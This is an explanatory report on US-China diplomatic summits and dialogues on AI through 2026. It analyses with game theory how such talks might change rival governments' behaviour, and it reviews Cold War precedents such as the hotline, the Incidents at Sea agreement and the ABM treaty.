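# Diplomatic summits on AI and security, and dialogue with China

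## What are AI summits and dialogues, and who speaks at them?

An AI summit is a meeting at which heads of state or government discuss artificial intelligence, or an international conference convened at that level. An AI dialogue is a series of talks on the subject that officials or experts hold between summits. Most of these meetings date from 2023 or later, though United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once activated) began about ten years earlier. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

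### Kinds of meeting

Leaders' summits are too short to settle much in detail, so the leaders approve what their officials have prepared or tell them to start work. Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, his first in a decade, was due to last less than forty-eight hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Xi Jinping Visits the White House* (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin talks on AI, but the talks began only in the week of the September visit. On 20 September, four days before the presidents met in the White House, their delegations spent hours in New York and agreed to set up the dialogue, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

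Officials discuss the details in talks of this second kind. The first such US-Chinese dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to it at Woodside, near San Francisco. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes the participants as mid-level officials and expectations on both sides as low.

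Multilateral conferences bring together many states, often with companies and researchers. In 2023 Britain held one on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the Netherlands held one on military AI in The Hague, the first in a series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). A UN expert group handles autonomous weapons. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI rule-making, but the United States has not endorsed that idea, so the choice of forum is itself disputed.

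Unofficial dialogues take place alongside the official ones. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks among private experts Track 2, and talks that mix the two Track 1.5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* recounts a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, three weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, during which a team from an American research institute sounded out Chinese counterparts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who has signed statements on "red lines" for AI alongside Western colleagues. People in these unofficial talks can't commit a government, but they can try out ideas that officials would hesitate to raise, and some of them later advise officials. China's foreign ministry, for example, has few AI specialists and relies on university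 experts.

### Kinds of result

The weakest result is a spoken understanding, because without a written text neither side can hold the other to what it said. On 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

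A readout is one government's own published account of a meeting, and a White House "fact sheet" on a summit is much the same thing. After the Geneva talks, each government issued its own readout and there was no joint statement. The American readout called the talks "candid and constructive" and mentioned China's misuse of AI, while in its own readout China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The timing of announcements can differ as much as their content. China's foreign ministry announced the new AI dialogue on 19 May 2026, in a statement that Xinhua carried in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, pointed out that the White House had not yet formally announced anything, although Trump and his Treasury secretary had talked about the dialogue on television.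 Comparing the two governments' readouts helps a reader judge what was agreed, because a point that appears in both is probably agreed, while a point in only one may just be something that government wished to emphasise.

A joint statement is a single text that the parties publish together. The Bletchley Park declaration and the "call to action" from The Hague are multilateral examples. Such texts carry political weight but have no legal force.

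A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is also a written agreement that is not usually legally binding, but it tends to be more specific and can name offices, procedures and deadlines. Washington and Beijing have been working on one about military crisis communication since September 2026. In mid-November the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that progress was slow because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the document should cover.

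A treaty is the most formal kind of commitment. It binds states under international law, and the US president can ratify one only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The United States and China have no treaty with each other on AI. The formality of a promise, from spoken word to treaty, is a better guide to how hard it is to drop than to whether anyone acts on it.

### Who speaks for each side

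The principal negotiators on AI are Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Neither runs AI policy at home, and both came to it through trade. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named He as China's representative in the tariff talks of May 2025, and Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as the US representatives. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) described He as "lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs". When the presidents put AI on the agenda, they gave it to the officials who were already meeting on trade. Bessent's department has no tradition of leading on AI, and his staff is small. In July 2026 Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report, wrote that Beijing would need a month of internal consultation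 to decide which ministries' officials to send.

The two militaries talk through a separate channel. The Pentagon (officially the Department of War) represents the United States, and the Office for International Military Cooperation represents China. The office is part of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) records the nineteenth annual meeting, between a deputy assistant secretary and a major general who is the office's deputy director. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* names its leaders as Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei. Defence ministers and regional commanders also meet occasionally.

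Because of this division, finance officials can end up speaking about military matters. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The ministries a government sends to a meeting show what it thinks the meeting is for, and they limit what the meeting can settle. The US-China talks in Geneva are the standard example. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department on the US side. On the Chinese side it lists the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry.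 China's co-chair was the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than an official from its arms control department, which suggests that Beijing treated the talks as part of managing relations with Washington. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme dangers, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

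Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* disputes half of that, saying that the American team also consisted of generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council. It gives this as the main reason the channel did not outlive the Biden administration. Watson's list does not settle the question, because it includes the Commerce Department, which housed the government's model testers, but she did not name any units.

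More broadly, Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows more than any other agency about testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. But companies submit their models voluntarily, and CAISI cannot block a release. China's foreign ministry can speak for the country abroad but lacks the rank to direct the planning commission, the internet regulator or the army. Even He Lifeng is responsible for only part of AI policy, because science and technology policy belongs to another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang. A promise from either delegation is therefore worth more when the agency that would have to carry it out takes part in the talks.

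### Why AI is a security subject

AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an intruder break in. One that helps with biology or chemistry can serve someone developing medicines or someone making a weapon. The US and Chinese governments have both acted on these worries. Since April 2024, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models under Top Secret conditions to see whether they could aid nuclear proliferation. The September 2025 version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists risks including misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control over AI systems.

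Armed forces also want AI to sort intelligence, steer weapons and advise commanders, which raises the fear that faster decisions will leave people too little time to stop an escalation. Accidents are another danger. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of expert views from AI Safety in China, includes a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Diplomats use "AI incident" for a failure, misuse or loss of control serious enough that another state may need to be told.

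Private firms develop AI and update it every few months, so governments are negotiating over technology they mostly do not own. An American executive order of June 2026 asks, but does not require, developers to give the government up to thirty days' access to their most powerful models before release, so officials can secretly test what the models can do in cyberattacks.

### The rivalry and the chips

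Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could talk to China about AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). In remarks that Geopolitechs reproduced, he said the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry. The best American models are closed, meaning that companies sell access but don't release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Business Times reported that by September 2026 Chinese firms' products were quickly catching up with the most advanced American ones. Comparisons of public models leave out whatever American laboratories have built but not released, so the gap may be larger than it looks.

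American officials and companies say that part of China's progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese government calls the accusation groundless.

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The ones discussed here apply mainly to advanced AI chips, especially those of the American firm Nvidia. Training a frontier model and serving it to millions of users both take very large numbers of these chips. A developer who can buy only older chips, or fewer of them, needs more time, money and electricity to get the same result. The controls slow a rival down but do not stop it, and they give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Trump made the second point on 20 November, when he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" but that China would make its own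 if America sold it none.

The rules cover more than chips. The Commerce Department has used the same regulations to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and in 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutes that evaluate models, on its trade blacklist. China has leverage through minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that Washington tightened its curbs again days before the Shenzhen summit and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Chinese delegates had complained about the controls in Geneva, but Greer said the controls were not on the AI agenda in New York in September 2026.

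### The main meetings, 2023 to 2026

- February 2023: first REAIM summit on military AI, The Hague
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- November 2023: Biden and Xi, Woodside, California
- 14 May 2024: first US-China intergovernmental dialogue on AI, Geneva
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- September 2024: second REAIM summit, Seoul
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, Lima
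- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi, Busan, South Korea
- 15–16 December 2025: US-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks, Washington
- February 2026: third REAIM summit, A Coruña, Spain
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi, Beijing
- 20 September 2026: Bessent and He Lifeng, New York
- 24 September 2026: Trump and Xi, Washington
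- 2–3 November 2026: US-China military working group on crisis communication, Washington
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi, Shenzhen
- Mid-December 2026 (expected): Trump and Xi, G20 summit, Miami

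## How can talk change what rival governments do?

No court enforces what leaders promise each other at a summit. If a government behaves differently after a meeting, its leaders may have learned something about the rival, they may see different gains and losses, or the meeting may have given their officials a deadline to finish a piece of work. Political scientists were studying these effects long before AI, often with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

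### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts states with householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whatever the British intended. AI that finds flaws in software raises the same problem, because the flaws can be either fixed or exploited.

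Leaders make the dilemma worse when they do not see it. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume the rival knows it too, and so takes the rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any nation which felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum that favoured building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, only Russia built or both built, but left out the case in which neither did.

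Mistaking a greedy rival for a frightened one can be worse than the reverse. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to satisfy him. Reassurance suits a frightened rival, but it can be hard to tell from outside whether a rival is frightened or greedy.

### When holding back pays

A numerical example shows where talk can make a difference. Two states must each choose whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are the payoffs to the state that is choosing (higher is better), and the other state faces the same table.

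| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back yields 4 if the rival also holds back and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing only when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

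A state that puts p, the chance that its rival will hold back, at 0.5 expects a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both held back. If talks persuade it that p is 0.8, the payoffs become 3.2 and 2.8, and it holds back. The talks change its estimate of p but leave both sides' weapons, budgets and aims the same. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but may each be tempted away by a rabbit. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone.

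If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint is worth 4p, which reaches that value only if p is at least 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, 5 against 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint (4 each) to a mutual race (2 each), but talk alone cannot get them there in a single round. Repeated play can help if each side detects cheating quickly.

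If racing alone is again worth 3, but the state that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because it has good defences, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis argues more generally that states that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other does. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb similarly argued that America's margin of safety could absorb a Soviet lead. The threshold also falls to 1/2 if holding back alone is still worth 0 but a mutual race is worth 1 instead of 2. Officials may therefore do as much good by convincing a rival that an all-out race is more dangerous than it had thought as by convincing it that their own state will hold back.

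### How talk can raise the odds

The simplest thing talk can do is correct a false belief. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. If one government fears that its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces in a single strike, it may attack first, even if such a strike is impossible. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the long uncertain period before very powerful AI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival, because states are most likely to misjudge each other then.

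In other cases the two sides already want to cooperate and lack only a common rule, such as who telephones whom or what counts as an AI incident. Neither side has a motive to lie about which number it will answer. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on communication games show that when speaker and listener want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) in which the speaker reveals everything. Agreement is harder when each side wants a rule but prefers its own. For example, China wants to put the United Nations at the centre, and Washington is reluctant.

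Reassurance is harder again, because a state that plans to cheat will also claim to be trustworthy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, looked for gestures that would distinguish the two. Spending money on a gesture is not enough, because a cheat may be willing to spend more to win trust than an honest state would. In the example, a state that prefers mutual restraint gains 2 when a mutual race gives way to mutual restraint, while a state that values racing alone at 5 gains 3 when it lures the other into holding back. Kydd's central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of cooperation. One such gesture is giving up a capability needed for cheating. Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War.

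Some evidence suggests that people respond to costly gestures in this way. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes had players act out Kydd's model in a laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. A laboratory cannot reproduce a government's fear of ruin, though. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly gestures mostly persuaded the people who needed reassurance least, so opinion split further. If officials respond like the public, a Chinese concession would reassure the American officials who already favoured dialogue and leave the others as suspicious as before.

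Meetings also give officials a deadline. Ministries with different interests can put off a common position for months, but a president with a fixed date for a summit needs something to announce. The new US-Chinese talks on AI, for example, began only days before the September summit. A deadline can keep an agreement that both sides want from stalling within either government. It does not change whether either side wants to hold back, though, and it may produce a text with little substance just as easily as a useful one.

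Finally, meeting in person may change how leaders judge each other. Marcus Holmes argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that people judge intentions partly from expression, tone and gesture, so a meeting conveys something that a letter does not. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler holds that a personal bond between leaders can lead each to see the other's moves as defensive when he would otherwise have suspected an attack. That would raise p without any concession. But leaders can misjudge people, as Neville Chamberlain did when he came away from Hitler in 1938 thinking him a man of his word. A bond between two leaders also lasts only as long as both are in office.

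### Why words may carry no weight

In the first, favourable version of the example, a state that has secretly decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too. It therefore wants the rival to hold back, just as an honest state does, and both will promise restraint. This means the promise alone is no evidence of what the speaker will do. Even in a Stag Hunt, where restraint is in everyone's interest, a promise alone does not change p.

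Economists call this sort of communication cheap talk. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines it as plain conversation that binds nobody and has no direct effect on what either side gains. The founding model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A better-informed sender observes a quantity, such as the strength of a new weapon on a scale from 0 to 100, and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, a sender with slightly different interests would distort them, and the receiver would learn to discount them. The sender can therefore credibly report only a range, such as "below 40". When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing useful. Vague phrases such as "candid and constructive", from the American readout of the Geneva talks, are roughly what this theory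 predicts.

Cheap talk is an extreme case, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places it at one end of a range, with facts the listener can check at the other end and lies that carry some penalty for the liar in between. Deception may harm a state even when nobody exposes it. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that merely keeping up a cooperative story can reassure a rival, because a hostile state has to make sacrifices to hide its real policy. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader's words can also become credible when businesses make expensive changes because they expect cooperation to follow. Aumann and Hart prove that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information, which favours a standing dialogue over an occasional summit.

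Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies two further obstacles by asking why rational states ever fight when fighting is costly. Suppose a strong state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. War is then worth 70 to the strong state and 10 to the weak one, so both should prefer any settlement that gives the strong state between 70 and 90. Fearon's first explanation for why they may fail to settle is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. With AI, a government might exaggerate what its laboratories can do to deter an attack, or play it down to avoid alarming the rival into racing, so the rival has reason to doubt what it hears.

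The second explanation is the commitment problem. A state may be unable to promise believably that it will keep a bargain both sides now want. Suppose everyone expects the strong state's chance of victory to rise to 95 per cent next year. It could then demand the whole prize, and the weak state would give way, because it would expect to gain only 5 from fighting and lose 10 in costs. War today is worth 10 to the weak state, so it may fight now, even though a lasting split of 80 to 20 would suit both sides. More honesty would not help, because the strong state may already be sincere in offering that split.

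Rapid progress in AI could produce such a shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, argues that the commitment problem is the greater of the two dangers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the problem from the side of a state that is close to an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage. That state tries to show beforehand that it would not use the system to override its rival's sovereignty. If the rival doubts this, it may attack before the system is ready. Changes of government make the problem worse. Jervis noted that decision makers cannot bind their successors, and the Geneva dialogue on AI did not continue after the administration that started it.

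### Which game does competition over AI resemble?

People who see the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma think a country gains more from getting ahead alone than from mutual safety. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes that passage and disputes it. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, applies the label to military AI, where the US and China would both be safer with restraint but neither dares to try it.

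On the other side, an essay in Fortune (2026) describes the competition as a Stag Hunt in which part of the stag is avoiding mistakes caused by poor communication. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premise that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that rivals would then have strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, that the winner might lose control of the system, and that whoever did control it could overthrow the government at home. Racing alone would therefore be a bad outcome even for the winner. They score mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1, with 2 and 0 for the two states when only one races. Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their argument requires that it go to the one that races. With these payoffs, a state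 does better by holding back whenever p, the probability that its rival also holds back, is above 1/9, so it could hold back even if it thought the rival would very likely cheat.

These scores are assumptions, and Katzke and Futerman show how a reasonable government might still race. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one otherwise, racing looks less dangerous.

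*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to build AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army. The type of game depends on the payoffs and the odds of winning. The first country to build the AI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates alone, the slower one still has a chance x of arriving first, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. Before subtracting c, the gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when that gain exceeds c. If the gap between A and B is 100 and x is 0.2, the gain is 30. A shared loss of 20 then leaves the countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while a loss of 40 makes mutual restraint stable. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases,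 because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will lose c anyway.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the possibility that a state would pause even if its rival raced. They assume that a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a rough figure from expert surveys, and they measure the harm of a catastrophe on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. When two equally matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and have little doubt about what it takes to win, the formulas imply that only a race is stable if the harm is below about 1.6, and that each state pauses whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between those thresholds, a race and a mutual pause are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If the states are twice as uncertain about what winning takes, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When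 one state is well ahead, the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it, and in that case trust does not help.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model of two firms that they think may also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they slow down to match the progress of safety work, and in between, either outcome can last. In all three models, a change in trust can change the outcome only within a certain range. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a time, so governments have a reason to discuss systems their laboratories have built but not released.

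Probably no single game describes how rival governments interact over AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races and autonomous weapons as Prisoner's Dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, and the setting of standards as a coordination game, where both sides mainly want to match. That division seems broadly right, and it implies that talk should help most with preventing accidents and agreeing on common procedures, and least with limiting weapons that could give one side an advantage. Even this may be too simple, since *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states.

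The main thing to find out about the race to build the most capable AI systems is how much the winner would gain. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the military gain would be large. He argues that a country without the most advanced AI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities, if necessary with nuclear devices smuggled in beforehand, so invading it would remain too dangerous. If he is right, racing alone is worth less than many strategists suppose. His argument does not cover the economic rewards, which could tempt a government to race anyway. How quickly followers catch up is a useful indicator of the gain, because a lead of a few months is worth less than a lasting one.

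Governments' statements about their own motives are harder to use as evidence. Bessent's remark that the United States could talk to China "because we are in the lead" might mean that Washington values its lead above mutual restraint, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It might equally mean that a state with a margin of safety can risk cooperating with its rival, as Jervis would predict.

A state's conduct is a better guide to which game it is playing. In a Stag Hunt, it should slow down when it has good evidence that its rival has done so, and it should welcome inspection of its own laboratories because it wants the rival to believe that it has slowed down too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would press ahead regardless and prefer promises that nobody can check. But refusing inspectors would not prove that a state is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because inspectors may also learn secrets unrelated to the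 agreement, which even an honest government has reason to guard.

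## What did earlier talks between rivals about dangerous technology achieve?

Rival governments negotiated over dangerous technology long before AI, and what some of them did afterwards is known. Four well-known cases come from the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a fifth is an understanding on theft by hacking that the United States and China reached in 2015. Finding out what changed is usually easier than finding out why, because governments often sign an agreement when they have already decided to behave differently.

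### The Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a settlement. Before they had finished their reply, a tougher message arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. On 20 June the following year, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva that set up a direct link for emergencies but did not limit any weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the link was meant to reduce the risk of an accident, a miscalculation or a surprise attack. It was a teleprinter line rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so the other had an exact text to translate and a little time to think.

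The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union had an early test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two countries backed opposite sides. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention. EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* notes that leaders used the line in other conflicts, and the two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

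Nobody can measure how much the hotline reduced the risk of war, because there is no record of the misunderstandings it may have prevented. A leader can also bluff by teleprinter as easily as by letter, so faster messages are not necessarily true. The hotline has probably lasted because each government wants the other to be able to reach it in an emergency, so neither gains by cutting it off.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

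A ship captain's actions could also start a crisis. During the 1960s American and Soviet crews flew low over each other's ships, bumped hulls and rehearsed attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the American aircraft carrier Essex, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Washington had proposed talks that spring, but Moscow accepted only in November 1970. Naval staff then settled the text of the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, and the two governments signed it at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

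The rules are concrete enough for a captain to apply on the bridge. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, reports incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and meets the other once a year to go through complaints. In 1973 the two sides extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. The rules leave out encounters between submarines, at American insistence. The agreement is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting the size or weapons of either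 navy.

Within two years the number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo, who takes the figures from a retired American admiral. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also reports a substantial drop over the first decade. During the Yom Kippur War in October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

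The agreement may not be the only reason incidents declined. Redden and Saunders (2012) point out in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that incidents had already fallen from late 1968 through 1969, partly because of American complaints. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships. By then both sides had reasons to want fewer incidents. Soviet intelligence ships now worked off the American coasts, where they were as open to harassment as American ones were near the Soviet Union. Soviet admirals worried that their inexperienced young captains might provoke an incident, and relations between the two governments were improving.

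Still, some changes in behavior are hard to explain without the yearly reviews. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when some type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed the way their pilots approached Soviet bombers. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the reviews survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, American officials counted six Soviet violations in eight days around a single ship, the Harlan County, and the navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to seek redress, so the delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish entertainment.

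The agreement also worked between meetings. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The American fleet commander recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and said they did.

The lull of 1968–69 lasted little more than a year, but the yearly reviews continued through the worst years of the 1980s. Shared interests seem to have made restraint possible, and the procedure helped it last. *Cold War at sea*, a dissertation on the confrontation, similarly concludes that the navy-to-navy channel changed the two navies' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did.

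Rules of this kind work less well when a government wants a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea, where the United States was testing a Soviet claim to territorial waters. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) notes evidence that incidents have been increasing even though more pairs of states have adopted similar agreements.

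### The Pugwash meetings and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

Private scientists did the groundwork for another agreement that President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, signed at the same Moscow summit. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs who had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. They were Track 2 talks, and organisers of unofficial dialogues on AI often cite them as a model.

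One of their subjects was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), which shoots down incoming warheads. A country that expects its rival to shoot down some of its missiles may build more of them. In 1964 American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues, added that a determined attacker could defeat the defences anyway, and proposed a treaty. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Premier Alexei Kosygin still told Johnson that it made no moral sense to limit defensive weapons. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits two senior scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade the Soviet government.

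The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States shut down its own, in North Dakota, within months of completing it. Each side checked the other by satellite, which was possible because the radars are enormous. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The limits on defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, but they did not stop either side from adding thousands of warheads to its offensive missiles in the 1970s and 1980s.

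Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. *Communicators in the Cold War* holds that Pugwash and a smaller US-Soviet study group radically changed Moscow's position on missile defence. Millionshchikov claimed more, tracing six treaties to Pugwash proposals in a September 1972 draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but he was a leading participant and was writing to impress his employer. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the case as a success for unofficial diplomacy but judges it about as likely as not that political leaders would have limited missile defences anyway.

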